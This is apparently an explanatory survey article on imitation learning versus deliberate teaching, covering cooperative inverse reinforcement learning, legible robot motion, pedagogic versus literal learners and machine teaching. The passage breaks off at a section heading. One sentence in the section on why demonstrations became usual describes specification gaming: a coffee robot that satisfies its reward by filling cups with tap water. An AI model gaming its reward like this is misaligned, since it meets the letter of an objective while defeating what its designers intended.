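# Learning from demonstration and learning from teaching: when showing a machine what to do trains it poorly

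## Performing a task, demonstrating it and teaching it

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, an expert performs a task, a computer records the performance, and a training algorithm adjusts a machine (the learner) until it behaves similarly. Engineers have used the method to fly model helicopters, tie knots with robot arms and play Go. Chatbot developers use a version of it when they train a language model on answers that people have written.

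Imitation learning always assumes that the training samples come from an expert carrying out the task, according to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024). But an expert carrying out a task is trying to get it done, and someone who wants an onlooker to learn the task may act differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food. With a complete novice watching, the same cook might make a point of washing their hands thoroughly in view of the novice after touching the meat, to signal that raw chicken should not touch the other ingredients.

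*Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) makes the corresponding claim about machines, that "demonstration of even an optimal policy is often not the best way to teach". For some tasks, though, the expert's performance is exactly the right lesson. Telling the two kinds of task apart requires some definitions.

### How a machine learns from an expert

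Suppose that a household robot has to learn to make coffee. At each moment it is in some state, which includes the position of its arm, the location of the cup and the level of the water tank. It can then choose an action, such as closing its gripper or pressing a button. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert. A reward function scores states or actions by how good they are for the task. For the coffee robot, it might give ten points for a full, hot cup on the table, and subtract two points for a spill and a fraction of a point for each second that passes. The optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward on average.

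The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. A person makes coffee fifty times by steering the robot's arm by remote control, a computer stores each state $s_i$ together with the action $a_i$ that the person took in it, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the robot's policy so that the stored actions become as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

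This is ordinary supervised learning, the kind used to train a program to label photographs. The formula includes neither a reward function nor the consequences of the robot's own actions.

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning for language models. The state is the question plus the part of the answer the model has already written, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the demonstration is an example answer. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) say that the earlier and much larger stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, is arguably imitation too, because people wrote the text.

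Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms search for a reward function that would explain the expert's actions, and the robot then learns how to earn that reward. This helps when circumstances change. A robot that has inferred that the goal is a hot, full cup of coffee with no spills can cope with a kitchen where the coffee machine is on the other side of the sink, while a memorised series of arm movements would fail there. Ho and colleagues point out that such algorithms typically assume the expert is only doing the task, not trying to show anyone how to do it.

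Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The robot tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring actions more probable. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, or on the probabilities that the other model assigns to its possible outputs. If a large network controls a coffee robot well, engineers can train a smaller, cheaper network to match its outputs in each state.

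The word "teacher" can be confusing in this literature. Roboticists commonly use it for anyone who demonstrates a task, and papers on distillation use it for the larger model, whether or not anyone chose that model's outputs to suit the smaller one. It is more useful to distinguish demonstrators from teachers by purpose. A demonstrator performs the task while the learner's training data are recorded, and a teacher chooses the training signal for its effect on the learner, though one person can do both.

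### Why demonstrations became the usual training data

People who can do a task can usually demonstrate it, but few of them can program a robot. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) give this as the basic motive for the field in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Chernova and Thomaz (2014) make the same case for household robots in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*. Manufacturers can't program everything in advance because every household has its own layout and rules, such as keeping a certain red-handled knife out of the dishwasher because it would rust. Most owners are not programmers, but they can show the robot what to do.

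Demonstrations also spare the designer from writing a reward function, which is harder than it looks. A coffee robot rewarded only for full cups could fill them with tap water. Researchers call it specification gaming when a machine satisfies the reward as written but not what the designer intended. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, people concerned with alignment have favoured imitation over direct reinforcement for this reason, presuming that a model trained on an expert's behaviour will reach the goal in the way the expert intended.

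Learning from demonstration has worked in several systems. In the late 1980s ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, learned to turn camera images into driving actions using a network with a single hidden layer of five units. Osa and colleagues recount that AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started from a policy trained on human games. Hillier and colleagues describe a common three-step recipe for making language models follow instructions, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then trains a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, and finally applies reinforcement learning against that reward model. Hillier and colleagues also cite work by Ramrakhya and others in which imitating 70,000 human demonstrations gave better results than imitating 240,000 trajectories from artificial agents, so human performance can be a very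 good source even in smaller quantity. In all these cases, the demonstrations had to be good enough and easy enough to collect, but they did not have to be the best possible training signal.

### Experts as advisers to other people

The suspicion that good performers may be poor instructors comes from research on humans. In *Expert Blind Spot*, Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001) argued that advanced knowledge can hide a beginner's difficulties from the expert, partly because practised steps become automatic and are remembered less well. In their algebra data, students solved over half of the problems worded as stories or sentences but under 30% of the equations. Middle-school teachers, who had less mathematical education, predicted the order of difficulty well (a rank correlation of 0.73). High-school teachers expected the equations to be easier, and their rankings were unrelated to the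 students' results. Nathan and Petrosino found a similar pattern among 48 trainee teachers in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*. Both studies measured teachers' judgements and did not test what pupils went on to learn.

*Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) measured how people performed after receiving advice. In one study, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played a word game and wrote advice, and 2,085 others played with or without a piece of it. Advice helped, but the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. Recipients still rated it more highly, apparently because it contained more suggestions. A study with darts gave similar results.

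The top players' advice was neither better nor worse than other players' advice. *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* (Young, 2022) adds that the experiments tested only short-term gains, and that people with more time might have benefited from the longer advice. The advisers also gave written tips, not demonstrations. For machine learning, the human studies suggest the hypothesis that someone can be good at a task without being good at passing it on, but they provide very little evidence about when this happens.

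### Two objectives

The hypothesis becomes exact once the two aims stand next to each other. A demonstrator picks the trajectory $\tau$ that earns the most reward $R$:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau} R(\tau)$$

A teacher picks a signal $D$ from the set $\mathcal{D}$ of signals on offer. Write $\pi_D$ for the policy that the learner has after training on $D$, $J(\pi_D)$ for the reward which that policy earns on average when the learner acts alone, and $c(D)$ for the cost of producing and delivering the signal. The teacher's choice is then

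$$D^{*} = \arg\max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \big[\, J(\pi_D) - c(D) \,\big]$$

*Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) uses an objective of this form, with a penalty that grows with the length of the demonstration. Children also kept demonstrations short in an experiment that the paper cites. When asked to show how a toy works, they demonstrated only part of it to a learner they had seen handle a similar toy.

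Only the second formula includes the learner. An expert barista's best performance is the same whoever is watching, but the best lesson for a robot with two arms and a wide camera view may be of little use to a robot with neither. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared a teacher that demonstrates an optimal policy regardless of the learner's preferences with one that takes those preferences into account, and found that the second can significantly improve the learner's performance.

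Part of the argument for teaching is true by definition. If the set $\mathcal{D}$ includes the expert's best performance, an ideal teacher does at least as well as a demonstrator on the teacher's own measure, because the teacher could always choose that performance. But real teachers have to predict $\pi_D$ before training, and a teacher with a wrong picture of the learner can choose something worse than a plain demonstration. In simulations by Grislain and colleagues, learners did better with teachers that modelled them individually, and the advantage grew as the teacher's model came closer to the learner's actual state. Even with a good model of the learner, finding the best lesson can be too hard. Walsh and Goschin found exact optimisation of teaching often intractable and used approximations instead. It remains an empirical question how much better the best lesson is than the best performance,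 and whether finding that lesson takes less effort than it saves.

The second formula allows for demonstrations, which are one kind of signal that a teacher may send. Hillier and colleagues list them with feedback, explanations and curricula (planned orders of tasks) as forms of instruction. If a pupil writes 18 + 17 = 25, a teacher can mark the sum wrong, write out the correct answer of 35, or remark that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Only writing out the correct answer is a demonstration. A teacher can also give an instructive demonstration, which is one that no expert would bother with when working alone, such as the conspicuous hand-washing. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that examples help, but they disagree about whether to choose them by how well they accomplish the task or by what the learner will do after training on them.

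### When the best performance is also the best lesson

Sometimes an expert's ordinary performance is also the best lesson. Walsh and Goschin describe a row of slot machines with different payouts and a learner who knows that exactly one of them is best. After seeing an expert pull the best lever once, the learner knows enough to play well. (Teaching it the payout of every machine is a different goal and would take many pulls of each.) The coffee example is more complicated, and the expert's performance is the best lesson there only if five conditions hold.

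1. The performance separates the right aim from wrong ones. Suppose that the barista always picks up the nearest cup, and the nearest cup is always a clean one. A robot that infers "take the nearest cup" and a robot that infers "take a clean cup" both fit the recording perfectly. Efficient performances are prone to this, because an expert has no reason to go out of the way to rule out a mistaken reading. Some aims may never show up at all: *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* mentions safety and fairness, which can play no part in the situations that happen to be in the data.

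2. The performance covers the situations that the learner will meet. Walsh and Goschin take their example from billiards, where a strong player uses each shot to make the next one simple. An onlooker therefore sees mostly easy shots and learns little about hard ones. A barista who never spills gives no lesson in what to do about a spill, and a clumsy robot will need one, the more so because one of its errors can lead to situations in which it makes further errors.

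3. The learner has the information that the expert used. The barista smells that the milk has turned and opens a new carton. To a robot with a camera and no nose, the two cartons look alike, and the recording contains a change of carton without any visible cause.

4. The learner is able to acquire the behaviour. The barista may pour with a flick of the wrist that the robot's arm cannot make, or follow a strategy too intricate for a small network to represent, in which case a plainer method would serve the robot better. Seita, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *ZPD Teaching Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, worked with nine Atari video games and several demonstrators of different skill, and found that the highest-scoring demonstrator was not always the best one to learn from.

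5. The action alone shows how to act elsewhere. The barista throws away the first cup of the morning. Is that because the machine has just been cleaned, because it was cold, or because the beans are new? In this kitchen the answer makes no difference. In another kitchen, with a different machine, the robot needs the reason, and a record of actions does not contain it.

How much each condition matters depends on the training method. A robot that only clones behaviour doesn't infer aims, so an ambiguous aim does little harm if the data cover every situation the robot will ever meet. It can keep taking the nearest cup, and that cup will be clean. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning can manage with patchy coverage if it has inferred the right reward function, but if it has inferred the wrong one, it will competently pursue the wrong goal in every kitchen it enters. Reinforcement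 learning after imitation can repair some gaps in coverage, because the robot then practises in situations that its own actions create, but it requires a reward function, which demonstrations had seemed to make unnecessary.

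## Demonstrations chosen to inform the learner

The barista whose nearest cup is always clean could show the robot that cleanliness matters, rather than nearness, by putting a dirty cup close by and reaching past it for a clean one. This takes a few extra seconds and makes the coffee no better, so it is useful only if the robot draws the right conclusion and later acts on it. Any account of instructive demonstrations therefore has to cover both how the person chooses what to show and how the robot interprets it.

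### A game with one payoff

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues treat the two choices as moves in a game between a human and a robot. Both players can see the state of the world, $s$, and each other's actions, $a^H$ and $a^R$. The human also knows $\theta$, the numbers that determine the reward function, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of $\theta$. After every move, both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.

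Even without instructions, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. They share a payoff, and they will earn less if the robot doesn't know $\theta$. The shared payoff also avoids a problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot that watches people in the morning could infer that they want coffee and adopt the desire as its own. In the cooperative game, the robot always aims to earn reward for the human, and it watches people only to learn what they find rewarding.

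The game also allows the teacher to demonstrate things that are not part of doing the task efficiently. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might show it where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left on the heating plate.

One version of the game has two phases, and it is the closest to learning from demonstration. The human and the robot take turns in the learning phase, and the robot then acts alone. Write $\pi^E$ for the policy of a human who takes the best-paying action on every turn as if no robot were watching, and $\mathrm{br}(\pi)$ for a best response to $\pi$, which is a policy that earns the most when the other player follows $\pi$. If the human follows $\pi^E$, the robot's best response is to infer $\theta$ by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and then to act on the average of the values that remain possible, weighted by their probabilities. Theorem 3 of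 the paper states that in some games of this kind

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

A human whose robot expects expert demonstrations can sometimes earn more reward for both of them by demonstrating something an expert wouldn't do. A single example is enough to prove this, so the result doesn't establish how many tasks are like the example or how much is at stake in them. In Walsh and Goschin's row of slot machines, for instance, pulling the best lever once is still the best lesson.

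### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the theorem with an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats all values of $\theta$ as equally likely. The human moves once, making two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then moves once, making 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

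An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. The expert has no reason to make one of each unless $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples will conclude that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it will conclude that $\theta$ is 0.5 and make 50 of each, since 100 items at 0.5 each are worth more than 90.

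Suppose now that $\theta$ is 0.49, so that the human likes staples very slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the human gets 0.02 less by making one of each. But the robot makes 90 more staples after seeing two staples, worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$, and 50 of each after seeing one of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

The same comparison shows how far from 0.5 the trick still pays. Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. The human is indifferent when

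$$51 = 92(1-\theta), \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

For a human who prefers paperclips, the condition is $51 = 92\,\theta$, so $\theta = 51/92 \approx 0.554$. Between those two values, the human does best by making one of each.

The robot's best replies stay the same once the human behaves this way. If the human makes two staples, $\theta$ is now between 0 and 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still the best reply. If the human makes one of each, the average is still 0.5. Each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so the pair is an equilibrium.

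The gain is nearly 5 points for a human who is almost indifferent between the two products, and it falls to zero at the edges of the range. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, it is only 25/92, or about 0.27 points, on top of the 69 points the pair would have earned with an expert demonstration. An instructive demonstration matters more where an expert's best actions reveal less of what the robot needs to know.

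### Instructive routes on a grid

A navigation experiment in the same paper is an example. A simulated human steers a robot across a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then starts again from a random place on the grid and collects reward by itself. The reward in each square depends on how close it is to each of 3 or 10 landmarks. The robot knows where the landmarks are but not how good or bad each one is.

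For the demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an expert that maximises its own reward with an instructive demonstrator that chooses the route $\tau$ by this rule:

$$\tau = \arg\max_{\tau} \big[\, \phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2 \,\big]$$

$\phi(\tau)$ records how much time the route spends near each landmark, so $\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta$ is the reward that the route earns. The term $\phi_\theta$ is the average record that the robot would expect from someone whose reward function is $\theta$. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to bring its single route closer to that average.

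In the illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot on the map and stays there. The robot learns where the best spot is and little else, which is a handicap when it later starts from somewhere else. The instructive demonstrator visits both good areas, and the robot infers a reward map much closer to the true one. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot had significantly less regret after instructive demonstrations, with 3 landmarks and with 10. (Regret is the reward that the robot misses because it acts on an inferred reward function and not the true one.)

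Regret also depended on how competent the robot expected the human to be. If the robot expected random wandering, it learned nothing from any route. If it expected perfection, it learned less than it could have, because many reward functions have the same perfect route and the human cannot show which one is right. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. Unlike a robot that expects perfection, such a robot can treat a visit to the second-best area as evidence that the area is fairly good.

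The human in this experiment was simulated by an algorithm with an exact model of how the robot would learn, whereas a real person would have to guess. Research in a related field also assumes that the learner is known, and computes the smallest set of examples that will teach it.

### Motion that gives away its goal

Roboticists had already studied the reverse case, in which a person watches a robot move and tries to infer its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if someone who already knows the robot's goal would have expected it, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. Experiments in the paper confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

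Imagine a robot arm that reaches for one of two cups standing side by side. The straight line to the left-hand cup is the most efficient path and the most predictable one, but for most of its length it could just as well lead to the right-hand cup. If the arm swings out to the left early on, the path is longer and the goal is clear almost at once. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual measure. If $\xi_{0 \to t}$ is the path up to time $t$, $g^*$ the true goal and $T$ the time at which the movement ends, then

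$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

This is the probability an observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the movement with a weight $f(t)$ that counts early moments more heavily.

Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far their algorithm could stray from the expected path and tested the resulting motions on people with no experience of the robot. Within the limit, people recognised the goal significantly better. Beyond it, they found the motion confusing and were less confident about what the robot intended. Later researchers have therefore considered predictability as well as legibility. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) scores a finished movement on both, measuring predictability by how probable each step was given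 the goal. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (March 2026) criticises a recent method for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are, which matters because an arm with only one cup in front of it has no need to exaggerate.

These studies measured whether people could name a robot's goal, not whether anyone learned a task. They are indirect evidence about teaching, but they suggest that a demonstration can be too strange to teach well.

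### Doing, observing and showing

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to people who demonstrate a task. Their model has three layers. At the bottom is someone who simply does the task, usually well but with occasional lapses. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most reward that this person can still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$P_{\text{doing}}(a \mid s, R) \propto \exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\}$$

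The larger $\lambda$ is, the more erratic the person. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps of a trajectory $j$ gives $P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)$, the chance that someone pursuing the reward function $R$ would produce that trajectory. An observer then reasons backwards by Bayes' rule, treating all reward functions as equally likely at the start:

$$P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R')}$$

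And someone who wants to show the task picks trajectories according to what the observer will conclude from them:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favors the clearest trajectory. At zero the choice is random, and as $\alpha$ grows the demonstrator settles on whichever trajectory gives the observer the most confidence in $R$. Ho and colleagues compare this with teaching the idea of an even number by example. The set {2, 2, 2} is correct, but a learner would probably conclude that "even number" means 2. The set {2, 18, 202} is much better.

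In a grid three squares wide and two high, the model's demonstrator prefers one of two equally good routes. The start is in the middle of the bottom row, and goals X and Y are in the top corners. A person heading for X can go up and then sideways, through a square that is just as close to Y, or sideways and then up along the edge. Both routes take two steps. In this example, which uses invented percentages, a person who wants X takes each route half the time, and a person who wants Y ends up at X by mistake, 10% of the time through the middle and 2% of the time along the edge. An observer gives X a probability of $0.5/0.6$, or 83%, after seeing the middle route, and $0.5/0.52$, or 96%, after seeing the edge route. The demonstrator only slightly prefers the edge route when $\alpha = 1$, but prefers it by about four to one when $\alpha = 10$.

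### What people do when asked to show

Ho and colleagues then tested whether people behave like this in two experiments, each with 60 online participants. In the first, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half received a bonus for reaching the right goal themselves. The others were paid according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves, and were told to show the partner where the reward was. After one exclusion, participants showing a partner took the path that best distinguished their goal on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. They did so even though every path ended at the goal and so eventually revealed it.

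The second experiment was a harder test, because the demonstration had to carry over to a new grid. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or worth minus two points, giving eight possible combinations. All participants knew which colours were safe. One group only had to reach the final square, while the other also earned whatever a second person would score on a different grid after watching them.

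People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing how to do it went through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth. They revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. The two groups did not differ in the points they won on their own grids. The study had 58 participants after two were excluded.

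In that last result, teaching carried no penalty because of the experiment's design. Participants could take extra steps on safe tiles without losing anything, so they could loop as often as they liked. A detour takes a cook or a surgeon extra time or materials, and the experiment did not test how much of either people would give up to help a learner.

Ho and colleagues also gave the recorded routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable. The algorithm does not account for teaching, but it still recovered the tiles' values more accurately from the showing routes than from the doing routes, for both people's routes and model-generated ones. Someone who stands on a purple tile with a white one next to it provides good evidence that purple is safe, even if the algorithm does not consider whether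 that person is teaching.

Behaviour cloning would not benefit in the same way, because an instructive demonstration needs a learner that infers its purpose. A robot that cloned the showing routes would loop pointlessly between safe tiles, just as one that cloned the barista in the dirty-cup lesson would take the cup further away. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) makes the related point that traditional methods of learning from demonstration will treat such lessons simply as poor performances.

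### Simulated teachers and learners

A learner could also take into account that the demonstrator is trying to teach. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues worked out what happens when both sides reason about each other in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Until then, computers could solve the cooperative game only for tiny problems. A planner had to consider every rule that assigns the human an action for each possible value of $\theta$, and the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of values. Malik and colleagues noticed that the human knows $\theta$ and can predict the robot's planned replies, so a planner can compute the human's best action directly and discard the other rules. On a problem with three values of $\theta$, this cut the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11.

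In the test problem, a human and a robot make a meal together, each preparing one ingredient per turn. The human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one portion of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes) but can't tell the robot which. In the computed solution, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, which a sandwich doesn't need. A human who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn. This wastes a turn, but starting with bread or meat would fit either recipe, whereas the robot can infer from the human's inaction that the goal is a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have started with tomatoes.

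In simulations with four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human behaved like this, even if the human made random errors. When the human chose ingredients as if working alone, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if the human also made errors.

Malik and colleagues trained four robots, two that expected to be taught and two that did not. The human's behavior mattered far more than the robot's expectations. Averaged over all the simulated humans, both robots that expected teaching succeeded about 77% of the time. Of the two that did not, one succeeded 76% of the time and the other, which expected the human to make errors, succeeded 66% of the time. A human who taught without making errors succeeded every time with three of the four robots, including one that did not expect to be taught.

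The two-agent simulations of 2022 separate the teacher's contribution from the learner's more clearly. In the short paper by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a program draws two coloured balls. Orange then orange reaches goal 1, as does pink then orange, but orange then pink reaches both goal 1 and goal 2. A tutor trained only to reach goal 1 uses any of these sequences. A tutor that also earns a bonus when its goal is recognisable draws pink then orange. It avoids orange then pink because that sequence reaches both goals, and orange then orange because the first ball doesn't yet show which goal is intended.

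Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested the same idea with simulated robot arms, three blocks and 35 possible arrangements. During its own training, the teacher could earn a bonus for working out, from its own movements, which arrangement it had been aiming for. The learner could earn the same kind of bonus. When two goals were easy to confuse, the teacher trained with the bonus gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for the teacher trained without it. The table gives the share of demonstrations whose goal the learner identified, and the share of goals the learner could then reach itself.

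| Which agent had the bonus | Identified, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reached, 100 per goal | Identified, 1,000 per goal | Reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Teacher only | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Learner only | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Both | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, better demonstrations raised the share of goals reached by about 12 percentage points, and the change to the learner raised it by about 35. With 1,000 demonstrations, both changes made little difference because the number of demonstrations had already resolved most of the ambiguity. Choosing demonstrations carefully therefore helps most when they are scarce. The set-up also made learning easier, because the teacher told the learner after every demonstration whether it had guessed the goal correctly.

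### Agreeing on what a signal means

The human can signal a wish for a sandwich by doing nothing only because both players use the same code. The robot expects anyone who wants soup to provide tomatoes, so it interprets inaction as a request for a sandwich. It would also start making a sandwich if the human had stopped because the phone rang.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem open. Their method finds the best pair of policies by assuming that the players can agree on everything before the human learns $\theta$, but they acknowledge that nobody can program a human to follow such an agreement. In the paperclip factory, the robot might read two staples as a request for paperclips, and two paperclips as a request for staples. If the human knows this, she does best to use the same code, and the robot then does best to keep it. This reversed code is therefore also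 an equilibrium, though it earns slightly less. The players can do much worse if they use different codes. If $\theta$ is 0.1 and the human makes two staples to request staples, a robot using the reversed code makes 90 paperclips worth 9 points instead of 90 staples worth 81.

In the model in *Showing versus Doing*, the observer interprets every action as if the demonstrator were just doing the task, and the demonstrator adjusts to this interpretation, which rules out backwards codes. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a family of models in which the learner also takes the teacher's helpfulness into account, the teacher adjusts to that, and so on until neither changes. A learner who believes that a teacher picked {2, 4, 6} to be helpful can conclude more from those numbers than if they had been drawn at random, but the extra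 conclusion is sound only if the teacher did pick them for that reason.

Malik and colleagues avoided the problem in a pilot study by telling participants which kind of robot they were working with. Twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, a "student" programmed to expect teaching and an "observer" that was not. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but the student did significantly better with five. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student. Many said, however, that they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible regardless of the partner. The study can't settle how the general public would behave, because it had only twelve participants and ten of them had a technical background.

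### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

A household robot will see its owner do many things, but only a few of them will be meant as lessons. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake a lesson for ordinary behaviour or ordinary behaviour for a lesson. In their terms, a literal human simply pursues the reward, while a pedagogic human tries to inform the robot. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of human it assumes.

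Their example is a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human uses grass and pavement equally often, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out treating both answers as equally likely, then sees somebody on the pavement. A literal robot still gives a probability of one third to the grass being allowed, while a pedagogic robot rules it out completely because a teacher would have used the grass. If the person was merely walking to work, the pedagogic robot has no good reason to be certain.

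Milli and Dragan prove that the same asymmetry holds in every game with a shared payoff. Write $H_0$ and $R_0$ for the literal human and robot, $H_1$ and $R_1$ for the pedagogic ones, and $U$ for the payoff. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

By definition, the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help. A pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human does, because a pedagogic human is defined as one who acts to inform that robot. A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The pedagogic robot is, also by definition, the best possible partner for a pedagogic human.

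They then tested the ranking on the coloured-tile data that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot watched a participant and had to pick the correct one of the eight reward functions. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, the situation the pedagogic robot was designed for, though that difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, so its failure to do better with real teachers came from how real people differ from the model.

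Some people who are supposed to teach don't, which explains part of the difference. Comparing participants one by one, Milli and Dragan found that the literal model better described 89.7% of those who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When they simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. This can't be the full explanation, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. The participants must also have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

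Giving the pedagogic robot a better description of human behaviour did not help either. A blend of the two models predicted the participants' moves far better than either alone, yet a robot that used the blend was no more accurate. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. Two models describe nine observations of behaviour, each produced by one of two possible goals. The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the second does, but it gives the true goals a combined probability of only 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the second. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second model, which would reverse the conclusion, but the observations it lists give 4/27.) A model can predict behaviour much better overall by capturing details unrelated to the goal, even if it captures the one relevant detail less accurately.

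This is a serious objection to robots that assume they are being taught, but it does little to weaken the case for instructive demonstrations. In the ranking, a literal robot does at least as well with a human who teaches as with one who does not. The standard algorithm in *Showing versus Doing* was also literal, and it still learned more from showing. In the kitchen simulations, too, success depended mainly on the human. Milli and Dragan draw a similar conclusion and suggest that designers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.

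Even against pedagogic robots the proof is weaker than it looks, because it gives an order and no sizes. If a robot's owner is teaching with probability $p$, the pedagogic robot is the better choice whenever

$$p\,\big[U(H_1,R_1) - U(H_1,R_0)\big] > (1-p)\,\big[U(H_0,R_0) - U(H_0,R_1)\big]$$

Suppose a pedagogic robot, which assumes that people are teaching it, gains 5 points when they are and loses 20 when they aren't. The assumption then helps on average only if more than 80% of the demonstrations it sees are meant to teach. If the gain were 20 and the loss 5, the threshold would be 20%. The proof doesn't show which case is typical, and the empirical test covers only one grid task, in which people taught another person rather than a robot.

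An owner could raise $p$ by announcing when a lesson begins. Ho and Griffiths note that people do this all the time, for example by catching someone's eye before showing them something, and that this kind of teaching depends on it. But an announcement doesn't guarantee a good lesson. Everyone in the showing group knew that someone would learn from their moves, yet 30% still behaved more like people who were just trying to reach the final square.

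## Choosing the fewest examples that teach a known learner

Machine teaching, also called algorithmic teaching, is the study of how good a lesson could be. The teacher is usually a computer program that is given the learner's learning algorithm and a target, which is what the learner should end up believing or doing. The program searches for the smallest or easiest-to-provide set of examples from which that algorithm will reach the target.

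### Two examples instead of hundreds

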